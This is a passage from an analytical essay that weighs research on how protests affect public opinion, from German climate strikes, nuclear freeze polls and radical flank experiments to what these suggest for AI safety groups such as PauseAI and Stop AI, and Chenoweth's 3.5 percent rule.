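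In a sample of 960 observations, the Green vote rose by an additional 0.76 percentage points in counties where participation was one standard deviation higher. The Greens had averaged 15.4 percent in the preceding elections, so this is about a twentieth of their vote. The paper gives the relative increase as 0.5 percent, which does not match its figures. Turnout barely differed, so the gain came mainly from people switching parties.

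The same pattern would appear if these counties were turning green anyway. The researchers found no such trend before the strikes, and they also used the weather as a check. Rain on 15 March 2019, the day of the first global strike, kept some people at home for reasons unrelated to local politics, and areas with low turnout that day also had less participation later. The researchers estimated a gain of 0.43 points using only the differences in participation that rain could explain. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.85, which only just supports a causal effect. A more conventional calculation gave 2.3 points but was too uncertain to rule out zero effect. Fabel and colleagues prefer the smaller estimate because it accounts for the similarity of neighbouring counties.

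Most strikers were too young to vote, so the strikes must have influenced adults. In a survey of 76,563 people, the link between local strikes and voting Green appeared only among parents with children of about the strikers' age. Local newspapers also carried 9 percent more climate coverage where participation was one standard deviation higher. These comparisons between counties cannot measure any additional effect the strikes had on the whole country at once.

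Brehm and Gruhl (2024), in *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, studied worry instead of votes. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey with interviews throughout the year, and compared answers from the 14 days before a protest with those from the 14 days after. They covered 17 dates between 2016 and 2020. Six had Fridays for Future strikes, and most of the others had civil disobedience such as blocking coal mines.

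Across 24,535 observations, the share of people with any concern about climate change rose by an average of 1.2 points after a protest. The rise was 0.98 points after Fridays for Future strikes, which was barely significant (p = 0.048), and 1.6 points after civil disobedience, but the difference between the two could easily be chance. Invented protest dates produced no significant effect. The real protests did not significantly change most of the other worries in the survey, such as those about pensions or immigration.

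An effect of about 1 point seems tiny next to the surge in the share of Germans who named the environment as a pressing issue, partly because 81 percent of Germans were already concerned about climate change in 2015, which left few people to persuade. The effect was larger when prior concern was lower. Brehm and Gruhl also counted someone as concerned whether the worry was slight or great, and found no significant increase in the share who were very concerned. The clearest change was therefore from no worry to at least some, which falls well short of naming climate change as a top issue. They also chose only protests that had appeared on the main evening news, so protests in general probably have smaller effects.

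In *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support*, Streyczek (2025) used the same household survey to study the 2022 protests of Last Generation, a German group known for blocking roads, and found no significant effect on climate worry or on support for the Greens. But only 1,068 respondents were close enough to a protest in place and time, and the results are compatible with effects ranging from a 6-point fall in strong climate worry to a 12-point rise. The sample was too small to detect the 1.2-point effect that Brehm and Gruhl found.

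Streyczek also found that support for the Greens and environmental worry rose a day or two before the protests. News about the environment had probably both changed people's opinions and prompted the protests. Someone who polled a month before such a protest and again on the day would wrongly credit the protest with a change the news had caused. This error is less likely with Fridays for Future's global strikes, because organisers had agreed the dates in advance.

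The evidence from the United States is more discouraging. Gethin and Pons, in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, identified 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022, on subjects including the environment, guns and immigration. An earlier version, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), reported that protests generated a lot of internet activity but had almost no effect on opinion or voting, except for the Black Lives Matter protests after the death of George Floyd in 2020. Brehm and Gruhl advise caution in applying their German results to countries with more polarised media, such as the United States.

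### The freeze's popularity and its weight in elections

No research on the nuclear freeze seems to be as careful as the German studies. The evidence consists of separate polls, often with different questions. In October 1982 Andrew Kohut, the president of Gallup, summarised his company's results on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982). *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's history of the campaign's dealings with the Reagan administration, describes a Newsweek poll from March 1982. The table adds two polls from Time.

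| Date | Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1981 to October 1982 | Gallup (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) | Support a mutual, verifiable freeze | Close to 70 percent, with little change |
| March 1982 | Newsweek (Maar) | Favour a freeze | 60 percent |
| October 1982 | Gallup (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) | Would not favour a freeze that left the Soviet Union ahead | 61 percent |
| October 1982 | Newsweek (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report) | More likely to vote against a candidate who opposed a mutual, verifiable freeze | 61 percent |
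| After the November 1982 votes | Yankelovich (Time) | Agree that foreign Communists had "duped" the leaders of the freeze movement | 39 percent |
| Late 1984 | Time | Better able to reduce the risk of nuclear war | Reagan 45 percent, Mondale 38 percent |

Gallup had been asking about a freeze for 15 months when Kohut spoke, so its series began around July 1981. Over that period the campaign won the Vermont town meetings and held the New York rally, but support for its demand hardly changed. Kohut said the idea had "immediate success". In the Newsweek poll, 43 percent of people had never heard of the campaign, so at least a few of those who favoured a freeze must have been unaware of it. Most Americans already liked the campaign's demand, so its protests had little room to make it more popular.

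Much of that popularity depended on the words "mutual" and "verifiable" in the question. Kohut said that 60 percent of Americans did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its side of a bargain, so many people were endorsing an agreement they doubted would hold. The conditions were also broad enough for opponents to accept. John Rousselot, a Republican congressman whom freeze supporters were trying to unseat, said on the same programme that he would favour a freeze between equals with proper monitoring.

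Support was also lower when people voted after hearing both sides. Maar reports that California's freeze proposition passed in November 1982 by only 52 percent to 48, after well-funded advertising for it and a determined campaign against it. California was President Reagan's home state and may not have matched the country, but the result was almost 20 points below Gallup's national figure, which is a large gap.

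Polls about the freeze's influence on elections need even more caution. In a Newsweek poll, 61 percent of people said they were more likely to vote against an opponent of the freeze, but Kohut said that the economy far overshadowed the issue nationally. John Isaacs, a lobbyist raising money for pro-freeze candidates, expected only 2 to 5 percent of people to base their vote on it. The California result fits his estimate better than Newsweek's poll, since the state's voters approved the freeze on the same day they elected Pete Wilson, who opposed it, to the Senate.

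A 1983 Gallup poll commissioned by the National Association of Evangelicals showed a similar pattern. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* (1983) reported that most evangelicals approved of Reagan's nuclear policies but would have supported a freeze under certain conditions. Their answers broadly matched the general public's, though more evangelicals had no opinion.

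By the 1984 election, which Reagan won easily, voters trusted him more than his Democratic opponent, Walter Mondale, to reduce the risk of nuclear war. If support for a freeze was still close to 70 percent, at least 15 percent of voters both wanted a freeze and trusted Reagan, its best-known opponent, more than Mondale to reduce that risk.

The freeze seems to have lost prominence before it lost support. Maar gives two main reasons why it did not decide the election. Politicians adopted its language while weakening its content, and Reagan's plan for a missile shield, announced in March 1983, offered voters another form of protection. If both candidates promise to prevent nuclear war, a supporter of the freeze can choose between them on the economy. Public fear had also eased. Powell, in a University of Chicago master's thesis, finds that expectations of nuclear war peaked in 1982 and were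 falling by late 1983.

Germans who became more worried about the climate in 2019 could vote for the Greens, a party focused mainly on that issue, so a small change in opinion could show up in the results. American voters in 1984, by contrast, had to choose between two large parties on dozens of issues at once.

### AI protests and support for a pause

No published study or poll series appears to isolate the effect of an AI protest on opinion or votes. One reason is that AI protests have been small. The Fridays for Future strikes drew hundreds of thousands of people in Germany and raised the share of people with any concern about climate change by about 1 point. PauseAI's largest march drew 1,000 people at most. Even if it had a tenth of the strikes' effect, which seems generous, the change would be about 0.1 points, too small for an ordinary poll to detect.

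The events of September 2026 make any effect of the protests harder to isolate. A poll taken in August and repeated after the November march would also capture the effect of Jacob Coxon's resignation and the headlines that followed. As with Last Generation, news probably both changed opinion and brought people onto the streets. The nationwide walkout of 20 October would be easier to study, because it happened in about 50 places on a date set in advance. Researchers could compare those places with similar ones that had no protest. But a typical site had a couple of dozen people, so they would probably find no effect.

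Polls show that an AI pause, like the nuclear freeze, was popular before it had a mass movement. PauseAI's first press release cited support of more than 60 percent, which the group cannot have created because it had not yet held a protest. Gallup's figure for the freeze was perhaps 10 points higher, but the freeze's largest rally was at least 750 times the size of PauseAI's, so public support clearly does not explain the difference in turnout.

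Support for an AI pause may depend on its wording, as support for the freeze did. Most Americans rejected a freeze that would leave the Soviet Union ahead, and they might feel the same about a pause that left China ahead. PauseAI calls for a binding international treaty, much as Randall Forsberg insisted that the freeze bind both sides. A poll that asks only about "a pause" does not show how many supporters would still back it if one country had to stop alone, or if it meant slower medical research or lower economic growth. In the British climate polls of 2019, the share of people who would significantly cut their flying was less than half the share who approved of the 2025 target.

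Support for a pause looks shallower than support for the freeze did, although the evidence is thin. By late 1982, candidates for Congress were advertising their positions on the freeze. In contrast, an Australian politician's aide told a PauseAI volunteer that they had never known a constituent to raise AI. The aide's account covers only one office and dates from before September 2026.

If opinion on AI follows the climate pattern, a change should appear first in polls that ask people to name the most important issue, because support for a pause and general concern about AI were already high. Even a sharp rise in those polls would not guarantee success in elections. The freeze was prominent enough in 1982 to win in most of the places that voted on it, but Ronald Reagan, its chief opponent, was re-elected in 1984.

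## Experiments and surveys on radical flank effects

Most causes have several groups working for them, and one group's tactics can change how people see the others. Polls about the cause as a whole miss these radical flank effects. In *Radical Flank Effects*, the sociologist Herbert Haines classes a group as radical or moderate by how far outsiders accept its aims, language and methods as legitimate. The same organisation can therefore count as moderate next to one group and radical next to another.

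Radicals can help moderates by contrast, because a group that lobbies and holds rallies looks reasonable beside one that blocks a motorway. They can also draw attention to an issue, and journalists and ministers may then turn to the moderates for proposals. But radicals can hurt moderates if people assume that all the groups are alike, or if opponents tell them so. Support then falls for the moderates and perhaps for the cause itself. These effects can occur together, so a study usually measures the net result.

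### Donations to civil rights groups

In a 1984 article, Haines argued that militant Black activists had helped the American civil rights movement, not provoked a white backlash against it as many people believed. As Social Change Lab's *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate* summarises his argument, white donors gave more to moderate organisations such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) once more radical ones existed. The more radical organisations included Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which few people would call radical today.

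Haines developed the argument in a 1988 book, which Mary Nell Morgan reviewed in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (1990). He collected figures on outside income from 1952 to 1970 for seven organisations, from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical groups lost income after 1965. He also noted that Congress passed the main civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 during a racial crisis, and that these laws met the moderates' long-standing demands.

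The data are weak, since Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46 percent of the income figures. He credited the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers with making moderates more acceptable, but neither was among the seven organisations. Donors also had other reasons to give in the 1960s, including television pictures of police attacking peaceful marchers. The direction of causation is uncertain too, since a group may turn to harsher tactics because moderates are already winning the attention and the money.

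### Experiments with invented groups

An experiment avoids that problem because researchers randomly assign who reads about a radical group. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, ran two such experiments online with Republicans, Democrats and independents. Each participant read about one invented group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied separately. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

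The first experiment had 1,116 participants and concerned animal rights. The group with moderate demands wanted better conditions on factory farms, and the one with radical demands wanted people to stop eating animals. Activists with moderate tactics held marches and teach-ins. Those with radical tactics blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. The second experiment had 1,656 participants and concerned the climate. The moderate demand was to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, and the radical demand was to end all use of them within one year. The activists with radical tactics damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

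The table shows average support for the moderate group, which everyone had read about in identical words.

| First group's demands | First group's tactics | Support for moderate animal rights group (7-point scale) | Support for moderate climate group (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.12 | 70.2 |
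| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Averaged over both kinds of demand, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points in the animal rights experiment and 3.8 in the climate experiment. Each gain is about 0.14 standard deviations, which is small. Willingness to sign the moderate climate group's petition or attend its events rose by about 4 points. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, four times what the moderates gained.

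Radical demands did not significantly change support for the moderates in either experiment, even though in the first they reduced support for the radicals twice as much as radical tactics did. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust actions more than mission statements. Radical tactics also appeared to increase support for the moderates less when the demands were radical too, by 0.05 points instead of 0.42 in the first experiment and by 2.6 instead of 5.1 in the second. These differences could be due to chance. If they are real, a moderate group benefits most from a flank that uses radical tactics to pursue moderate demands.

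The researchers attribute the gain to a contrast effect. Participants who had read about radical tactics rated the moderate group's tactics as less radical and identified with the group more. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats, and support for the wider cause, such as climate policy in general, did not fall.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design encourages participants to contrast the two groups, because they read about both within minutes. Participants also received a separate name and a clear description for each group. News readers rarely get such clear distinctions, and a movement's opponents have reason to blur them.

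There is stronger evidence that radical protests reduce support for the radicals themselves. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. They counted a protest as extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. Extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five, largely regardless of participants' politics. People found the actions immoral, felt less connected to the activists and so identified with them less. Feinberg told PsyPost, in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support for social* (2020), that extreme protests against Trump made people more willing to support him.

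Willer and Feinberg worked on both sets of experiments. The results are partly compatible, because a radical group can lose support while the moderates beside it gain. They conflict on support for the cause, which fell in most of the 2020 experiments but not in the 2022 ones. One possible reason is that everyone in the 2022 experiments also read about a respectable group, so people who disliked the radicals could back that group without giving up the cause. Participants in the 2020 experiments had no such alternative in view and may have turned against both the radicals and the cause.

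Other experiments make this less certain. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two by Nylund and colleagues, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded property and sprayed it with paint. The extreme tactics hurt the activists' standing, but the researchers found no evidence of damage to the wider climate movement or to climate action.

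### Replication and distancing

*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reported a much larger benefit to moderates than Simpson and colleagues had. In one of its experiments, participants read a fictitious news article about two groups protesting a university's cuts to sustainable catering. Support for the peaceful group was half a standard deviation higher when the other group harassed people and injured a security guard than when both were peaceful.

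Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, repeated this comparison with 127 Americans and found almost no difference (0.03 standard deviations). With so few participants, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.32 to 0.38. It rules out the original result, at least for Kane's participants, but is compatible with the effect of 0.14 found in the 2022 experiments. An experiment needs about 1,600 people, close to the number in Simpson and colleagues' climate experiment, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.14. Small experiments on this subject will mostly find either no effect or an exaggerated one.

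Support for moderates also seems to depend on what they say about the radicals. In *They're going too far*, a preregistered experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, support for a moderate climate group rose in the presence of radicals only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions. Moderates who endorsed those actions gained no support. The moderates in the 2022 experiments said nothing about the radicals and still gained a little support, so silence may be enough when people can already tell the groups apart.

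### Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth

Just Stop Oil was a small British group, founded in 2022, that wanted the government to stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. From 7 to 11 November that year, its activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and brought traffic to a halt. The group had told Social Change Lab the dates in advance, so researchers could interview people before the protests. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*.

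YouGov interviewed 1,741 people on 4 November and interviewed 1,415 of them again between 14 and 21 November. The moderate group was Friends of the Earth, a large, long-established environmental charity. Support for it rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth (p = 0.007) and to identify with it more (p = 0.004).

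Social Change Lab equates the rise of 2.6 percentage points with 1.75 million people, but its own figures suggest that greater awareness of Just Stop Oil accounts for only part of that rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil rose by 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point of awareness went with an extra 0.09 points of support for Friends of the Earth. Even if that link is entirely causal, greater awareness would explain a rise of only about 0.02 points, or about a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support.

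The obvious rival explanation is COP27, the United Nations climate summit, which began on 6 November. People who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both the summit and the motorway protests. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil should then also have been linked to support for climate policies, and it was not. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Asking about the two organisations one after the other may also have increased the contrast.

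Support for climate policies rose from 4.28 to 4.49 between the interviews, which the researchers attribute to the summit. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were, if anything, slightly less supportive of those policies, but the link was not significant (p = 0.19). A moderate organisation can evidently become more popular without its policies doing so. There were also signs of polarisation. Greater awareness of the radicals went with lower support for climate policies among people who identified little with Friends of the Earth, and with higher support among those who identified with it strongly. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared different people, but not when they tracked changes in the same people.

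*Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn’t lead to a loss* examines Just Stop Oil's earlier campaign against oil depots, in April 2022, and reports no significant change in concern about the climate, support for the group's goals or support for more fossil fuel extraction. Coverage of Russia's invasion of Ukraine was displacing news of the protests, and 63 percent of people said they knew of them.

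### Attention and its price

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, followed Just Stop Oil until it announced an end to its disruptive protests in March 2025. They call the survey evidence for flank effects very small and consider the question open. Their evidence on media attention is much stronger. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march in London at least a hundred times the size of any Just Stop Oil protest, yet Just Stop Oil got more newspaper coverage that month.

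Press coverage of Just Stop Oil rarely explained what the group wanted. Only about 14 percent of articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83 percent had heard of the group, but just 17 people could describe its demand with reasonable accuracy. Reporters also quoted activists about half as often in June 2023 as in April 2022, and instead quoted politicians and annoyed members of the public. The Daily Mail used the word "eco-zealots" in nearly a third of its articles on the group.

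Newspaper articles on oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of the protests. The government was deciding on new licences at the time, so the protests cannot explain the whole increase. In May, more people supported than opposed a ban on new licences, which the activists wanted. By July, more people opposed it, mainly because Conservative voters had changed their minds. By February 2025, supporters outnumbered opponents again.

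Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift to the government's arguments about energy security, since so few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. But the group may still have contributed to it. The energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" while defending new licences. Only 16 percent of the public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, and voters who dislike a group can turn against a policy that ministers link to it, even if they don't know what the group demands.

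The protests also had legal consequences for activists. Ministers cited Just Stop Oil when they tightened the law on protest, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of its activists to between four and five years in prison. The police have used the new laws mainly against the group, but the laws apply to everyone who protests in Britain.

Insulate Britain is the more hopeful case. The group blocked major roads to demand home insulation, and the public disliked its methods. It later declared that its direct action had failed. Transformer reports that Social Change Lab nevertheless credits the roadblocks with massively raising the profile of insulation, and that moderate groups then made progress towards real policy changes. Berglund and colleagues also accept that the group drew attention to the issue. The group's name stated its subject, which probably helped. But energy prices in Britain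 were also rising sharply, which gave politicians a strong reason to discuss insulation anyway. It is therefore easier to credit the roadblocks with the greater attention than with the policy changes that followed.

### Longer periods and divided audiences

In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied several years of German news. They used a language model, checked against human readers, to rate how favourable 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments were to Fridays for Future. They then tested whether coverage of the road-blocking group Last Generation changed those ratings more than coverage of Fridays for Future itself did.

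Over 30-day periods, for every ten additional articles, the odds of a more favourable news report on Fridays for Future were 20 percent higher if the articles were about the more radical Last Generation than if they were about Fridays for Future itself. This was because reports became less favourable after heavy coverage of Fridays for Future but stayed level after coverage of Last Generation. The difference seems to reflect boredom with the moderates more than admiration for them.

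Ten more articles about Last Generation raised the odds of a favourable view of Fridays for Future by 7 percent in comments on left-leaning outlets and lowered them by 5 percent in comments on right-leaning ones. These effects did not last. Over longer periods, Mayrhofer and colleagues found a flank effect only among left-leaning commenters, whose support for Fridays for Future grew more slowly with coverage of the radicals than with coverage of Fridays for Future. People who comment on news sites are unusually engaged, so the size of these effects among the general public is unknown.

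A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radicals usually either raise or lower support for moderates. Many of the studies it covered found that moderates benefited, but harm was more likely where radicals used violence. In the experiments, however, moderates gained even though the radicals threw stones or injured a guard. The most likely explanation is that participants in an experiment know exactly which group was violent, whereas after a real attack police, politicians and journalists may spend weeks asking who else was involved.

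### Stop AI, the hunger strikes and the OpenAI lockdown

Stop AI grew out of disagreement with PauseAI's rule that its members must not break the law. Farahn Morgan (2026) reports in UnHerd that Guido Reichstadter, who had a background in climate protest, met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI, and that the two bonded over the idea of civil resistance. They helped to start Stop AI, which wants a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks) and anything more capable. Its members have blocked the entrances of office buildings and chained the doors shut.

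Stop AI has also tried to use the courts to gain attention. In November 2025 an investigator went on stage at a public event and served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to appear at the trial of activists who had blocked the company's door. Stop AI said a jury of ordinary people would hear about the threat of extinction for the first time. In February 2026 Reichstadter and another member were still awaiting trial.

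The hunger strikes of September 2025 were a different kind of escalation. Reichstadter, who had left Stop AI the month before, sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. The filmmaker Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He told Transformer that a one-day PauseAI protest was no way to pressure a company, and that doing so required "actually being annoying". Outlets including The Verge and Business Insider covered the strikes, but neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind responded.

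None of the experiments provides much evidence about hunger strikes. The extreme protesters in the 2020 experiments harmed or disrupted other people, whereas hunger strikers mainly harm themselves. Observers could find this admirable or alarming, and either reaction might affect how they see other AI campaigners.

Stop AI's most damaging episode came in November 2025. Its newly elected leader, Matthew Hall, had been moving the group away from focusing only on extinction. In Morgan's account, Kirchner walked out of a planning meeting, later returned to ask for access to the group's money, and hit Hall several times when he was refused. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner apologised, but the group expelled him, and he disappeared. A member of Stop AI warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down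 its San Francisco offices. Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner was still missing three months later.

In that episode, people feared an attack on AI workers, but the reported violence was against a fellow activist. News coverage still presented the lockdown as a response to a threat from an AI safety activist, which is how one activist's conduct harms the reputation of others. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI added that it had no affiliation with Kirchner or his organisation. The Austrian experiment suggests this was the right response.

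### PauseAI as moderate group or flank

PauseAI, which holds legal marches and asks for a pause, is more moderate than Stop AI, which blocks doors and asks for a permanent ban. Based on the experimental evidence, PauseAI might gain slightly from the comparison, but only if people know both groups and can tell them apart.

AI safety activism probably doesn't meet that condition. Half of Britons already supported Friends of the Earth when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, and 87 percent said they had heard of Just Stop Oil. PauseAI is surely far less familiar than either. PauseAI and Stop AI also have similar names, and Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI, so an opponent could easily present them as one movement. Social Change Lab itself thinks the benefit may depend on a large movement with a clear difference between radicals and moderates. A person who first hears of AI protest through a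 blockade or a lockdown is closer to the 2020 participants, who disliked extreme activists and usually became less supportive of their cause, than to the 2022 participants.

Mayrhofer and colleagues suggest that experiments capture people's first reaction to unfamiliar activists, and that annoyance may fade as people get used to protest. British and German audiences had seen years of climate protest by 2022, but most people have barely encountered protest over advanced AI, which is another reason to take the laboratory results seriously for AI safety activism.

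PauseAI is radical compared with the policy organisations, which seek measures such as safety tests and transparency rules. Some activists hope that a loud demand for a pause will make those measures look modest. The 2022 experiments give this hope little support, because groups that combined a radical demand with lawful tactics, as PauseAI does, did not significantly raise support for the moderates. A radical demand without radical tactics seems to provide little contrast with moderate groups.

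The experiments also sampled the general public, whereas policy organisations mostly need the trust of officials and legislators. Anton Leicht worries that protesters will damage that trust by discrediting reasonable organisations. An official who receives a think tank's paper and then sees protesters outside the building might come to doubt both, or might be relieved to have someone sensible to talk to, as Haines believed Congress was in the 1960s. The surveys and experiments do not show which reaction is more common, because none of them tested officials.

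Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, shares Leicht's other worry, about misguided proposals. Nguyen cites the water use of data centres as one subject on which the two sides cannot agree. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who co-wrote the Just Stop Oil survey, replies that technical and policy experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. She takes the fear of polarisation more seriously. She told Transformer that radicals can raise an issue's prominence so that "all boats rise", but that violence can bring a whole movement down.

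Activists add that the quiet approach has not protected the gains it made. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, the European Union moved to delay and weaken its AI Act, and a network of pro-AI political funds launched in 2025 with more than $100 million. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US argues that a pause is already popular and that his organisation's job is to turn that support into action. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK points to the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with mass support and took 20 years to win its first major law.

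These replies make a good case for public pressure in general, but a weaker one for a confrontational flank. De Simone wants to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States, and the German comments suggest that radical protest makes this harder. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's organisers, told Morgan that for her the campaign is about being "anti-establishment" and "anti-fascist". If the public came to associate AI protest with those aims, PauseAI might gain supporters on the left but lose conservatives who also want a pause.

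## Cross-national data and the 3.5 percent claim

Extinction Rebellion set out to mobilise 3.5 percent of the population because Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist now at Harvard, had found no campaign since 1900 that failed after that share of a country's people took part. The claim gives organisers a target and suggests that a movement can win without persuading most of the public. But the campaigns Chenoweth studied were trying to bring down governments or win independence, and AI safety activists aren't trying to do either.

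### The dataset and the 2013 talk

In 2006 Chenoweth was a doctoral student who thought that removing a dictator usually took force. Chenoweth tells the story in *The success of nonviolent civil resistance*, a 2013 talk in Boulder, Colorado. At a workshop on nonviolent resistance, Chenoweth kept objecting that the successes under discussion were probably exceptions, and Maria Stephan, later a co-author, suggested testing this with data. Chenoweth spent the next two years recording every known violent or nonviolent campaign since 1900 that had tried to overthrow a government or liberate a territory and had at least 1,000 observed participants.

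The first version of the dataset covered 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They included India's independence movement, Danish and Norwegian resistance to German occupation, and the movements that overthrew Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines and Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. In their 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan reported that 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns had succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

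The 3.5 percent figure came after the book. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, traces it to further work Chenoweth did for a workshop with activists. Researchers used to say no government could survive if 5 percent of its people rose up, an idea the political scientist Mark Lichbach had discussed in 1995. Chenoweth told the Boulder audience that the number might be lower. No campaign in the period had failed after achieving the "active and sustained participation" of 3.5 percent of the population, and every campaign that passed that mark was nonviolent. In the United States at the time, 3.5 percent was about 11 million people.

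Chenoweth did not measure whether participation was "sustained". According to a guide from the Commons Library, an online collection of resources for activists, the participation figure is the number of people seen at a campaign's largest single event, usually a demonstration. It therefore does not distinguish a campaign that filled the streets every day for a month from one that did so once. A campaign counted as successful if it achieved its full aims within a year of its peak and there was evidence that it had contributed to the result.

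Crowd estimates are also too rough to support a threshold with a decimal place. Organisers' and police estimates of the September 2019 climate strike in Berlin differed by a factor of 2.7. An error of that size could turn a true turnout of 3.5 percent into a recorded 1.3 percent or 9.5 percent. Many of the campaigns in the dataset also took place under governments that had good reason to hide the numbers.

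### How few campaigns passed the threshold

A 2019 BBC article, republished by Transcend as *The '3.5% Rule'*, names three campaigns that reached 3.5 percent: the Philippine movement against Marcos, Estonia's Singing Revolution in the late 1980s and Georgia's Rose Revolution of 2003. Three other examples often given from before 2007 bring the total to six: the fall of communism in Czechoslovakia and in Albania, and the 2005 protests in Lebanon.

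Six successes in a row are unlikely to be luck. If these campaigns had only had the 53 percent chance of an average nonviolent campaign, all six would have succeeded about 2 percent of the time. But six successes do not prove that failure is impossible, or even rare. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures among n campaigns is

(1 − f)^n

If the true failure rate were 39 percent, six campaigns would still have about a 5 percent chance of all succeeding. By the same 5 percent threshold, twelve successes out of twelve would be compatible with a failure rate of 22 percent.

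Even these figures make the claim look stronger than it is, because Chenoweth chose 3.5 percent after looking at the data. Any set of campaigns that includes failures has a size above which none failed, which is the size of the largest failure. The 3.5 percent threshold is roughly that size. A larger failure would have raised the threshold, and a later campaign did raise it by failing at a larger size.

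Small countries also have an advantage. Estonia had about 1.5 million people, so 3.5 percent was roughly 55,000, and a single gathering in the capital could reach that number. The Philippines is the only large country among the six, and campaigners there needed around 2 million people.

### Chenoweth's cautions of 2020

Chenoweth's April 2020 paper, *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, reports that an uprising in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 decisively failed even though over 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. The other case usually cited is Brunei, where British troops helped put down a revolt in 1962. That revolt falls within the period Chenoweth had described in Boulder, so it counts against even the original wording of the claim.

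Chenoweth points out that Bahrain and Brunei were both small monarchies with powerful foreign backers, Saudi Arabia and Britain respectively. This explanation is sensible and fits the theory that large crowds win by making soldiers and officials change sides, since foreign troops have no relatives among the protesters. But it was offered after the campaigns had failed, and somebody applying the 3.5 percent rule in Bahrain in 2011 would have expected the protesters to win.

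Most mass nonviolent movements that succeeded never reached 3.5 percent, according to the same paper. Reaching the threshold also does not guarantee success. Chenoweth now calls it a rule of thumb and thinks momentum, organisation, leadership and staying power are probably as important as the number of participants. These factors often come first and make high participation possible.

The paper also warns against treating the rule, which describes past campaigns, as a prescription for new ones. People in the original campaigns weren't trying to reach 3.5 percent, because they had never heard of the figure. Their crowds were usually "the tip of the iceberg", in Chenoweth's phrase, with much wider support among people who stayed at home. A modern movement could use social media to assemble a crowd of the same size without that support. Chenoweth says no one knows whether the rule will hold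 once people deliberately aim for the number.

Chenoweth has since found that both violent and nonviolent revolutionary movements have succeeded less often in recent years, as governments have learned how to deal with them. The 3.5 percent rule, which is based on data from 1900 to 2006, may therefore be out of date even for the kind of campaign it describes.

Chenoweth doubts that the figure applies to movements with other kinds of goals. In a 2016 radio interview, before Extinction Rebellion existed, Chenoweth listed anti-nuclear, economic justice and gender rights campaigns and said of their success rates, "we don't know yet".

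### Extinction Rebellion's use of the claim

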